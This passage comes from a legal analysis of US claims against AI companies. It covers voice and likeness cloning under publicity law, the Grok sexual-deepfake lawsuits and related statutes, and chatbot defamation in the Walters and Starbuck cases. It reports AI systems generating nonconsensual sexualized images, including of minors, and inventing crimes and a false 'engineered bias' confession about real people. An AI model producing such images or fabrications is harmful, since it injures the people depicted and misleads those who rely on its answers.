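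General-purpose image generators have no such catalogue of faces, so their makers are harder to sue on this theory. A plaintiff could try to show that the company learned about her later, for instance because she complained and the system kept producing copies. She could also rely on California's court-made right, which doesn't require knowledge. A suit by the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians against Suno, an AI music generator, may give a clearer answer. According to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, they allege that the company extracted and exploited the attributes that identify them.

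If a user supplied the fake, the company may also claim protection under Section 230, as Meta did when the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued it over scam advertisements that used his image. The user can be liable as well as the company. Oetken noted that Lovo's subscribers could face claims under New York law for what they made with the cloned voices, even though Lovo had promised them full commercial rights.

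### When someone else owns the photograph or recording

Defendants often argue that a publicity claim is really a copyright claim, which only the copyright owner can bring. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Under the two-step test that federal courts in California use, section 301 preempts a claim only if the claim concerns the kind of thing that copyright covers, such as a photograph or a recording, and the right asserted is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as copying or distribution.

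In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), the Ninth Circuit ruled against former college basketball players who objected to the sale of photographs of their games, because they were in effect trying to stop the distribution of copyrighted pictures. The court said they might have won if the seller had used their likenesses on merchandise or in advertising. Young's claim survived on that basis because he objected to advertisements for the app, not to the clips themselves.

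David Greene, a former public radio host, says that the male voice in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts, imitates his. He sued in a California state court, and Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his real complaint was about copies of his broadcasts. In July 2026, Judge Breyer sent the case back to state court (*Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order*, 2026). He reasoned that Greene objected to the system's imitation of his voice, not to the recordings that may have gone into the system. Nobody can own copyright in a voice. Breyer relied on *Midler v. Ford* (1988), in which the Ninth Circuit let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car advertisement that used a hired imitator. Google denies copying Greene and says the voice is that of a paid actor. Vondran (2026), in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*,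 stresses that the order settled only which court will hear the dispute.

Five days later, another federal court in California ruled against a model named Delacruz, holding that copyright law displaced her right of publicity (ROP) claim. Roc Nation had paid to photograph her for a swimwear campaign. She alleged that she had agreed only to social media use and that the company put the pictures on billboards. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet, who reports the case in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented* (2026), thinks she would have decided the other way.

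The two cases are consistent because Delacruz objected to the further use of particular photographs she had posed for, while Greene objected to new speech that no one had recorded. Most AI fakes also show or say something that was never recorded, so copyright law should usually not displace their victims' claims. Victims can lose that advantage depending on how they plead. Someone who complains that a company trained on her photographs is objecting to copying, and a court may well decide that the photographer should have sued.

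Copyright offers little help to someone whose voice a system imitates, even if she owns the recordings. Oetken let Sage sue over Lovo's use of her original recording, but he dismissed both actors' copyright claims over the clones because the Copyright Act allows people to imitate the sounds in a recording.

### When the copy is protected expression

The First Amendment protects films, jokes and news reports about real people, which limits the right of publicity. To apply that limit, California courts use the transformative-use test, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). An artist had sold T-shirts with charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was one of the raw materials of a new work or the substance of the work itself. It decided against the artist because his drawings were conventional portraits whose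 value came from the comedians' fame.

Realism counts against the defendant under this test. In *Hilton v. Hallmark* (2009), a greeting card put Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress, and the Ninth Circuit declined to hold that even this was transformative as a matter of law. NeoCortext argued that swapping a face creates a new work, but the judges thought a jury could disagree, because the clips still showed Young in the role that made him known. By the same reasoning, a lifelike fake of an actor doing what he is famous for has a weak claim to protection, and an obvious caricature of him as a medieval king would have a stronger one.

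New York has no such test. Its statute exempts newsworthy uses and matters of public interest, and courts generally don't apply it to creative works. But a company that uses someone's identity for advertising or trade needs written consent, even if the result is inventive. The plaintiff must also be recognizable. In *Lohan v. Take-Two*, the 2018 ruling that Oetken relied on, the actress Lindsay Lohan lost because the video-game character she objected to was too generic to be recognized as her.

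### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

Tennessee, home of the country music industry, passed the ELVIS Act in March 2024 to deal with voice cloning. It made two changes that also help people outside the music business. Anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public without permission can be liable, even if they aren't advertising anything. The Act also allows suits against anyone who distributes software or a service whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization.

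That second rule avoids the argument that the user made the copy. But it fits a voice-cloning app much better than a general chatbot, since a court would struggle to find that the chatbot's primary purpose is to produce unauthorized likenesses. The Act covers every individual, famous or not, and lets a record company sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. A plaintiff can recover her losses and the defendant's profits, and can ask for an injunction.

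The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would give people in every state a similar right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The person, or whoever holds the rights, could sue anyone who makes or distributes an unauthorized replica, or a company whose products are primarily designed to produce such replicas. Individuals would owe at least $5,000 for each work containing a replica and companies $25,000. An online service that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Platforms could avoid liability by taking replicas down after notice. The bill exempts news, documentaries, satire and parody.

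For an ordinary person, these sums would be much more than California's $750. But the bill would not have helped Angwin, because Grammarly used her name, not her voice or face. Senators introduced the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it in 2025. Congress had not passed it by March 2026, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Copies of the dead

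In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the family of Bela Lugosi, who played Dracula, sought a share of the studio's income from merchandise with his face on it. California's Supreme Court held that his right to exploit his likeness ended when he died. The legislature later created a separate right that lasts seventy years after death, and New York created one in 2021 that lasts forty. Whoever holds the right after a death can sue much as a living person can. Johnny Cash's estate is now suing Coca-Cola under the ELVIS Act. According to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025), the estate alleges that an agency working for Coca-Cola hired a tribute singer to sound as close to Cash as possible. Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit* reports that the company admits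 the voice is not Cash's but denies the estate's core allegations.

Most families have no comparable right. The California and New York rights protect only people whose identity had commercial value when they died, or acquired it because of their death. The parents of a murdered girl whose case became famous might qualify, but a widow who finds a chatbot speaking in her late husband's voice probably would not. New York also requires that the person lived there at death and died after the law took effect in May 2021. The widow cannot sue under her own right of publicity, because the voice isn't hers, and claims for defamation or invasion of privacy generally belong only to the living. Tennessee and Illinois do not require that the dead person's identity ever had commercial value, though in Illinois the use itself must be commercial.

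Where the right survives death, relatives may not hold it, because it is property that a performer can sell or leave to anyone in a will. In California, the holder must also register with the state before claiming damages. Since 2025, California has set minimum damages of $10,000 for an unauthorized digital replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording, more than thirteen times the minimum for a living person under section 3344. New York tightened its own rules on replicas of dead performers in December 2025.

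## Claims over sexual deepfakes

The right of publicity protects the commercial value of a person's face. A fabricated nude picture causes a different injury to the person shown, and since 2019 Congress and several state legislatures have passed statutes to address it. Judges have hardly begun to apply these laws to AI companies, because the first large group of cases dates from January 2026.

### Grok and the scale of the problem

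Nearly all of those cases concern Grok. The main one began with Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which dates the trouble to December 24, 2025, when xAI made Grok's image editing available to everyone on X. Users could have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted, and Grok published the results from its own account. Users soon asked for revealing pictures of women who had not consented. xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 8. A week later it announced that Grok would stop making such edits of real people in some places, but according to the complaint, these did not include the United States.

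Nobody knows exactly how many people Grok depicted this way. *The New York Times* reviewed nine days of Grok's posts and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualized pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images of women, men and children in eleven days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Plaintiffs and a federal judge have since relied on this second, more complete estimate. But "sexualized" includes swimwear, and several of the statutes below require nudity or sexual conduct, so probably far fewer people have a claim under them than these figures suggest.

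### *Doe v. X.AI*

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI on January 15, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Eight days later, Jane Doe of South Carolina filed a class action in the federal court for Northern California over a photograph that Grok altered. She says the original showed her fully clothed and the fake put her in a revealing bikini. She alleges that more than a hundred people viewed the altered image in three days, that nothing on it indicated it was fake, and that she lost about five hours' pay trying to get it removed and warning people about it. The audience and the lost pay should help her show a concrete injury.

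Her original complaint contained eleven claims, all under state law, which protect quite different things:

- **Safety.** Doe claims that Grok had a design defect or, alternatively, a manufacturing defect, and that xAI was negligent. She argues that other companies filter their training data, screen requests and check images before showing them, and that Grok should at least have been able to delete its own posts when the person depicted objected.
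- **Identity.** She brings both California versions of the right of publicity. Her theory is that the ability to undress people attracted subscribers, and that the free period in December and January worked as a trial offer.
- **Reputation.** The defamation claim is that viewers would think she had posed for the picture and chosen to publish it.
- **Privacy and peace of mind.** She claims intrusion, a breach of the privacy right in California's constitution (which binds companies as well as the state), and intentional infliction of emotional distress.
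- **The public.** She also claims public nuisance and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law.

Some of these claims are weaker than others. Doe posted the original photograph herself, which makes her intrusion claim harder to win. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property and can win only an injunction and the return of money. Doe never paid xAI anything, so there may be nothing to return to her. For the emotional distress claim, she must show conduct so extreme that a civilized community would not tolerate it. That is usually hard, but she can point to xAI's decision to keep selling the feature after the complaints began.

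None of the eleven claims relies on a statute written for sexual images, probably because the picture showed Doe in a bikini. The general claims don't require nudity, so they can cover people the specialized laws leave out.

The proposed class is everyone in the United States depicted in a "sexualized or revealing" deepfake that Grok made and disseminated. Doe's lawyers said the class had at least hundreds of members and asked the court to make xAI identify them. At the $750 minimum under California's publicity statute, damages for 100,000 members would total $75 million. An amended complaint raised the number of named plaintiffs to four, including a man from New Jersey. Another plaintiff, South Carolina Roe, learned in February that police had arrested her father, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. She alleges that he used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared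 those images on X, and the plaintiffs do not allege that she uses X, so her position is closer to that of the 80 women whose pictures stayed in users' accounts than to Doe's.

In May 2026, xAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs use their real names. Judge P. Casey Pitts refused on July 30. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that he found their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable. The law blog internetcases gives another reason: anyone who learned the names could look for the images, which would worsen the injury. Without anonymity, a victim would have to link her name permanently to the images in order to sue. The order protects the plaintiffs' names only in public filings. xAI can still learn who they are during discovery, and the judge could require full names at trial.

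No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of Doe's claims is legally sound. xAI has asked the court to stop the case, and the parties also disagree about the terms of service that direct X's users to courts in Texas.

### Suits over images of minors

Three Tennessee teenagers brought a separate class action in March 2026. Lieff Cabraser (2026), their law firm, says people used Grok to turn real photographs of the teenagers into child sexual abuse material. The firm alleges that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a generator that could do this, while refusing the preventive measures that every other major AI company used. Michigan Public reports that plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined through the same July amendment that added Stability AI.

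These plaintiffs' case depends more on what xAI knew, and they do not need to argue about whether a bikini is sexual or whether a viewer would believe the picture. The Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather generated more than 7,000 images of her and traded them with others. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), she also alleges that xAI alerted the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the national clearinghouse for such reports, but sent only the original, innocent photograph and later failed to answer police requests for the rest. If discovery supports this, she could argue that xAI knew enough to act and did very little. xAI would reply that it reported the account, as federal law requires.

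More suits are pending. One proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, accuses xAI of training Grok on the model's own abusive output. If that were true, a court order to delete only the images would not undo the harm, because the model would have learned from them. A brief by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) lists two more cases filed against xAI in Arkansas in July.

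### *Al-Khatahtbeh v. X.AI*

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, sued xAI and X on November 18, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she alleges that several accounts asked Grok for sexual versions of a photograph she had posted of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Grok allegedly posted pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, and one with the hijab and her clothes removed. She says X then hid the images from her while other users could still see them, and that some were still public in March.

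She brings seven claims where Doe brought eleven. She drops publicity, defamation, nuisance and unfair competition, keeps design defect, negligence and emotional distress, and puts California's deepfake statute first. To use that statute against the companies, she needs a court to treat them as the source of the pictures. Her lawyers argue that a user's prompt is "a request for material; it is not the material itself", and that Grok generated the images and posted them from its own account. The argument also helps her against Section 230, which protects companies from liability only for content supplied by others. xAI will probably compare Grok to an editing program, whose maker is not the author of what customers produce with it. That comparison is weaker for Grok because an editing program does not publish the result.

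She also states that she has never had an account with xAI or agreed to its terms. Doe and the other plaintiffs who posted on X will have a harder time avoiding X's own contract terms, though Al-Khatahtbeh also used X.

Besides money, she wants a permanent injunction requiring the companies to delete every sexual image of her that they control, refuse requests to undress identifiable people, and remove reported material within 72 hours of written notice. The deletion order resembles those that courts make in ordinary privacy cases. Because a general ban on undressing real people would protect millions of others, a judge may ask why one plaintiff is entitled to it.

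### xAI's suits against its users

xAI has responded partly by suing its customers. In July 2026 it sued a Grok user in federal court in Texas, accusing him of using the system to make abuse images. It relies on an indemnity clause in its terms of service, under which a user promises to cover the company's costs from claims that his conduct causes. Techdirt reports that xAI wants him to pay for the lawsuits his victims bring against it. xAI also told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the national center, which led to at least 244 arrests.

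An indemnity does not reduce what xAI owes a victim. If she wins, she can collect from the company, which must then try to recover the money from the user. xAI's suits support its account, in which users break clear rules and the company is another injured party. They may also help victims by producing evidence about what a user did. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt that xAI is suing over a use that its own product allowed and that Musk had joked about.

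### What federal law gives adults

Since October 2022, section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code has let a person sue over an intimate image of her that someone disclosed without her consent. The defendant must have known that she did not consent, or recklessly disregarded whether she did. She can recover her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees, and can ask the court to stop the disclosure. The statute has exceptions, including for matters of public concern and for most commercial pornography.

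Congress wrote section 6851 for genuine pictures, and it is doubtful whether the law covers fabricated ones. It protects an "identifiable individual", meaning someone whose body appears "in whole or in part" in an intimate image and whom viewers can recognize by face, likeness or another feature. A plaintiff can argue that a face is part of a body, so a fake that keeps her real face is enough. The company would answer that the image must show that individual's own private parts, and that those in a fake are not any real person's. The company's reading is probably the better one, and Congress's use of a separate term, "digital forgery", when it legislated on fakes in 2025 supports it. Someone whose picture is wholly or partly fabricated can include a section 6851 claim, but she should not depend on it.

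The 2025 law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are genuine or realistic fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. Victims cannot sue under the Act, either for publication or for a platform's failure to remove an image, but a court that convicts the publisher must order the publisher to compensate the victim.

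The Act came too late for the first Grok cases. X took three days to remove Doe's picture in January, before the Act's removal deadline applied. The Act might not have helped her anyway, because it borrows section 6851's definition of an intimate image, which a picture of someone in a bikini does not meet.

The DEFIANCE Act would fill this gap by amending section 6851 so that the subject of a digital forgery could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed it, or who knowingly made or kept it in order to disclose it. People who solicit and receive forgeries could be liable too. The fixed award would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, and the plaintiff could claim the defendant's profits. Labeling the picture as fake would not be a defense. The bill clearly covers a person who orders or spreads a fake, but it is harder to apply to a company.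 xAI could say that an automated system produced the image and that none of its staff knew about it. A plaintiff might answer that xAI knew what Grok was producing in January, even if it did not know about her.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports. It then needed to pass the House of Representatives. Like the NO FAKES Act, it will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends.

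### What federal law gives people depicted as children

Section 2255 of title 18 gives a much stronger claim to people who were victims of certain federal sex crimes as minors. They can sue for the resulting injury at any time, including as adults, and recover either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. A court can also add punitive damages.

The listed crimes include knowingly distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material, which federal law defines to include pictures altered so that an identifiable minor appears in them. The doubt over fabricated images under section 6851 therefore does not arise. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer had altered stock photographs of two girls to make courtroom exhibits for clients accused of possessing such material. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, upheld an award of $150,000 to each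 girl without requiring proof of the size of her loss.

A claim under section 2255 is straightforward against the person who made or traded the images. A plaintiff suing an AI company must prove that the company itself committed one of the listed crimes, which usually means showing that it knew what it was distributing or holding. The Wyoming plaintiff's allegation about the tip is therefore important. Companies will also raise Section 230 as a defense. Courts have accepted it in several section 2255 cases over material that users uploaded, but those cases did not involve a picture generated by the defendant's own system.

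### California's deepfake statute

California has let people sue over sexual deepfakes since 2020, under section 1708.86 of its Civil Code. The person depicted can sue anyone who creates and intentionally discloses the material and who knew or should have known that she did not consent. She can also sue anyone who intentionally discloses material that another person made, if they knew that she did not consent to it. The material must show her nude or in sexual conduct. A notice saying that the material is fake is no defense.

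AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, changed the amounts a plaintiff can recover and lets the person depicted also sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps create or disclose a sexual deepfake. A hosting or payment company that keeps a service running is presumed liable if the service's main purpose is making sexual deepfakes and the company does not stop within thirty days of receiving evidence about the service. Grok has many purposes, so a plaintiff has to show that xAI created and disclosed the picture or helped a user do so.

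A successful plaintiff can recover the defendant's gains from the material, plus her choice of actual losses or a statutory award. According to Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint, the award is $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She seeks the highest amount. Before AB 621, the maximums were $30,000 and $150,000.

Her case could show how the statute applies to pictures like those Grok made in January. The images of her in bikinis and lingerie probably fall outside its definition of nudity, but the one with her clothes removed may meet it, depending on what it shows. Her complaint describes the removal of her hijab as an attack on her religious identity, but section 1708.86 does not recognize that harm separately, so she would have to recover for it as emotional distress.

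### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has gone further by regulating the tool. Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on August 1, 2026, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable viewer would think it belonged to that person. The ban exempts tools that depend on the user's technical skill, such as a conventional photo editor.

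The person depicted can sue whoever broke the ban. She can recover up to three times her actual damages, including for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction. She does not have to show that anybody posted the image, that the company knew about it, or that it was careless. The ban takes its definition of intimate parts from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so a picture like Doe's might qualify. The 80 women in the earlier example, whose images never left their users' accounts, could sue under this law and would not need a federal court to hear the claim. The person who requested the picture is not liable under the ban, because he does not control the service.

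The state's attorney general can separately seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The legislature assigned that money to grants for organizations that support crime victims, so none of it goes to the person depicted.

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. The company calls the ban overbroad, since it could apply to shirtless men, harmless pictures in swimwear and political satire. Its example, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), is an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also says that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion. The enacted text contains no exception for people who consent, which supports its complaint that the ban can reach consensual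 pictures.

Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's requests to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, refusing a temporary order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. He relied mainly on xAI's failure to show irreparable harm, and little on free speech. xAI had waited almost three months after the state enacted the law before suing, which he said "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). It had not shown that penalties or lost customers were likely soon, and it had by then disabled the feature for users in the state (Ticong, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, 2026). The harm from blocking the law was plain, and xAI did not dispute that Minnesota has an interest in preventing nudified images.

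According to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026), Frank noted the legislature's conclusion that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough", which explains why a state might regulate the tool. He called the constitutional question complex and left it for later. On September 9 he also refused to suspend the ban during an appeal.

On October 2, however, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states, granted xAI that suspension. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Kosseff wrote in November, in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026), that the appeal could settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can penalize it. The Supreme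 Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it. If the judges treat xAI like a bookseller, the ban is at risk. Minnesota can reply that Grok, unlike a bookseller, creates new material for each user.

The order's effect on victims is unclear. A court order normally binds only the parties, and xAI sued the state, not the people its system might depict. A Minnesotan might still be able to bring her own suit, though a judge would probably wait for the appeal.

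### Three images

Suppose a Minnesota woman finds three realistic nude pictures of herself on a social network. At a user's request in the fall of 2026, the network's chatbot generated them and posted them from its own account. She is an adult who lost $2,000 in wages, and a jury values her distress at $20,000, so her actual damages are $22,000. The table assumes that each statute is in force and applies to her.

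| Statute | What she could recover | Who would owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6851 | $150,000 if it covers fakes, otherwise nothing | Whoever disclosed the images, knowing of or recklessly ignoring her lack of consent |
| Section 2255 | Nothing as an adult; $150,000 if the images showed her as a minor | Whoever committed a listed crime |
| California, section 1708.86 | $4,500 to $150,000, or up to $750,000 with malice, plus the defendant's gains | Whoever created and disclosed the images, or knowingly or recklessly helped |
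| Minnesota's ban | Up to $66,000, plus punitive damages | The company that controls the chatbot |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal within 48 hours, but no award in a suit of her own | The platform must remove them; a convicted publisher owes restitution |
| DEFIANCE Act, if enacted | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to harassment, stalking or assault, plus profits | Whoever knowingly made, disclosed or solicited them, as the bill defines each |

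Section 6851 provides one fixed sum and does not mention a separate award for each image, so the woman should expect $150,000, not $450,000. The California figures are multiplied based on the claim in Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint that the statute sets an amount per violation, but a court might count three pictures posted together as fewer than three violations. The woman would also have to persuade the court to apply California law to a Minnesotan. Doe faces the same problem, and her lawyers propose a separate South Carolina class in case they lose on that issue. Courts will not compensate anyone twice for the same loss, so the woman cannot simply add up the rows.

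Under California's statute, the chatbot's company and the user might each blame the other. If the company created and posted the pictures, as Al-Khatahtbeh argues, the user did neither. But he asked for them publicly, knowing what would happen, and after AB 621 she can sue him for helping. Minnesota could also seek up to $1.5 million from the company for the three uses.

If the user had kept the pictures to himself, the claims under section 6851 and California's statute would fail, because both require disclosure. Those claims would probably also fail if the pictures had shown her in a bikini. Minnesota's ban could still apply in either situation, but the Eighth Circuit has suspended it.

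## Claims over false statements

The main claim over a false statement generated by an AI system is defamation, which belongs to the person or business the statement describes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules like this one can already deal with AI and that legislatures should mostly leave those rules alone. US courts have so far handled chatbot cases under ordinary defamation law, but they have not settled whose state of mind counts when no human wrote the statement.

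### The elements, applied to a chatbot's answer

The wording varies by state, but a plaintiff generally must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed her.

Plaintiffs can often easily show that an answer was false, since many of these answers describe crimes and lawsuits that never happened. It is harder to show that the answer was a statement of fact, because a joke or an obvious fiction does not count, and AI companies argue that users know not to take a chatbot's answer as fact.

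The statement must also be about the plaintiff. This is usually clear because the user typed her name, even if the system confused her with someone else. James Keene worked undercover in prison for the FBI, trying to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The system seems to have confused him with the suspect.

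Publication requires only that one person other than the subject receive the statement. In the suit over ChatGPT and a stalker, the former boyfriend clearly published the false reports. The claim against OpenAI is harder to make because ChatGPT gave the reports only to him, and he presumably knew they were false.

The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A private person must usually prove negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care over the truth. Under the standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The evidence of actual malice must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. People prominent only in a particular controversy count as public figures for statements about that controversy.

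Harm can be financial, reputational or emotional. Many states presume harm from the gravest accusations, such as committing a serious crime, under a doctrine called defamation per se.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights nonprofit. The answer included a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that the chatbot had made up the accusation.

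Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the Gwinnett County Superior Court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in January 2024. The one-page *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. In May 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning at length.

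Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings about mistakes and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". ChatGPT had also displayed warnings that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Cason concluded that the answer did not defame Walters, because Riehl did not believe it.

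That reasoning depends heavily on Riehl's inside knowledge and the specific warnings he saw. A landlord who looks up an applicant and glances at the summary has no such knowledge and may see no such warning. Goldman, a law professor, observes that if general disclaimers were enough, nobody could win a case like this. Cason did not need to hold that they were, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

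Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, since even a careful developer would have to pay for every error. Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but he did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Goldman notes that industry practice is a difficult standard to apply to OpenAI because the company is large enough to set it.

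Third, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not claim presumed damages without showing actual malice, because the accusation involved a matter of public concern.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robert Starbuck says that he repeatedly warned Google about its AI's accusations against him, that strangers asked him about them, and that the accusations made him fear for his family. He first complained on X in December 2023, after Google's chatbot Bard tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee emailed him to help, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had not succeeded and had resigned. Google made Bard part of Gemini the same month. Starbuck wrote to the company's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

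His suit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, all after the second letter:

| Subject | Number | What the answers allegedly claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 9 | Assault or harassment of several women, rape of a minor, abuse of a teenager in a youth group, pressure on adult-film performers |
| Stalking and abuse | 4 | Abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, stalking, a conviction for violating a restraining order |
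| The Capitol riot | 4 | Involvement in the riot of January 6, 2021 |
| Danger to children | 2 | A nanny's accusation of abuse and neglect; an unacceptable risk because of a criminal record |
| Other crimes | 2 | A 2001 assault conviction; shooting a man in the leg |
| Military service | 1 | Falsely claiming to have served |

In its motion to dismiss, Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Google did not argue that the statements were true. It also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling of July 24, 2026 does not settle that question.

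To show publication, Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements. He also alleged that two other people approached him in 2025, one to ask about assault allegations and one who believed he had taken part in the riot. His largest figure, 2,843,917 users who had received false information about him, came from one of the chatbot's answers. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its answer.

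Judge Adams let the allegation stand under Delaware's lenient test. She reasoned that it was at least possible that the tool kept track of users, had counted correctly, and had answered without manipulation by Starbuck. To reject the number, she would have had to draw an inference in Google's favor before anyone had seen evidence. But the count is probably another invention, because chatbots ordinarily can't see other people's conversations and will often give a precise total whether or not anyone has counted. If Google's records don't support it, Starbuck may have to find the two people who approached him. His lawyer told the judge that they would probably have to testify.

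Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own statements to prove actual malice. He alleges that it attributed its answers to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to reject it without discovery. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert 2026) also singles out the theory as the striking feature of the case. The alleged confession has the same weakness as the user count, since the chatbot could have made it up.

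Google cited *Walters* on both publication and malice, and Adams gave several reasons for not following it. Cason had ruled in *Walters* after discovery, with evidence of what Riehl saw and thought. Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. Google's disclaimers were not in the complaint, and Adams refused to assume which warnings Google had shown to which users. Walters had shown only that OpenAI knew its product could make mistakes, while Starbuck alleged that Google meant to harm him and had ignored specific complaints.

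The damages argument depended on the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where courts do not presume harm from defamation. Adams found that Starbuck's claim would survive under that law too, because emotional distress counts as harm in Tennessee. Starbuck had described death threats, fears of an attack, and the arrest of someone for threatening to kill him.

He had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the riot. Claims Journal reports that he dropped that case after a settlement in August 2025, so no court ruled on it.

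### Whether a warning letter proves fault

Starbuck's letters are better evidence of what the company knew than the chatbot's confession is. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so any false answer that follows a complaint is a new publication by a company that has already been told the claim is false. A newspaper usually prints an article before its subject can complain, so the complaint is weak evidence of what the editors knew when they published.

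Google replied that Starbuck had not attached the letters to his complaint, and that he had sent them to lawyers rather than to the engineers responsible for the answers. The second objection rests on a rule that a plaintiff suing an organization must "bring home" actual malice to the people responsible for the publication, so knowledge elsewhere in the organization is not enough. Adams thought it possible that the letters had listed the same falsehoods and had reached people who could have acted but did nothing. Because teams manage these systems, she was not convinced that the legal department had no part in policing the answers.

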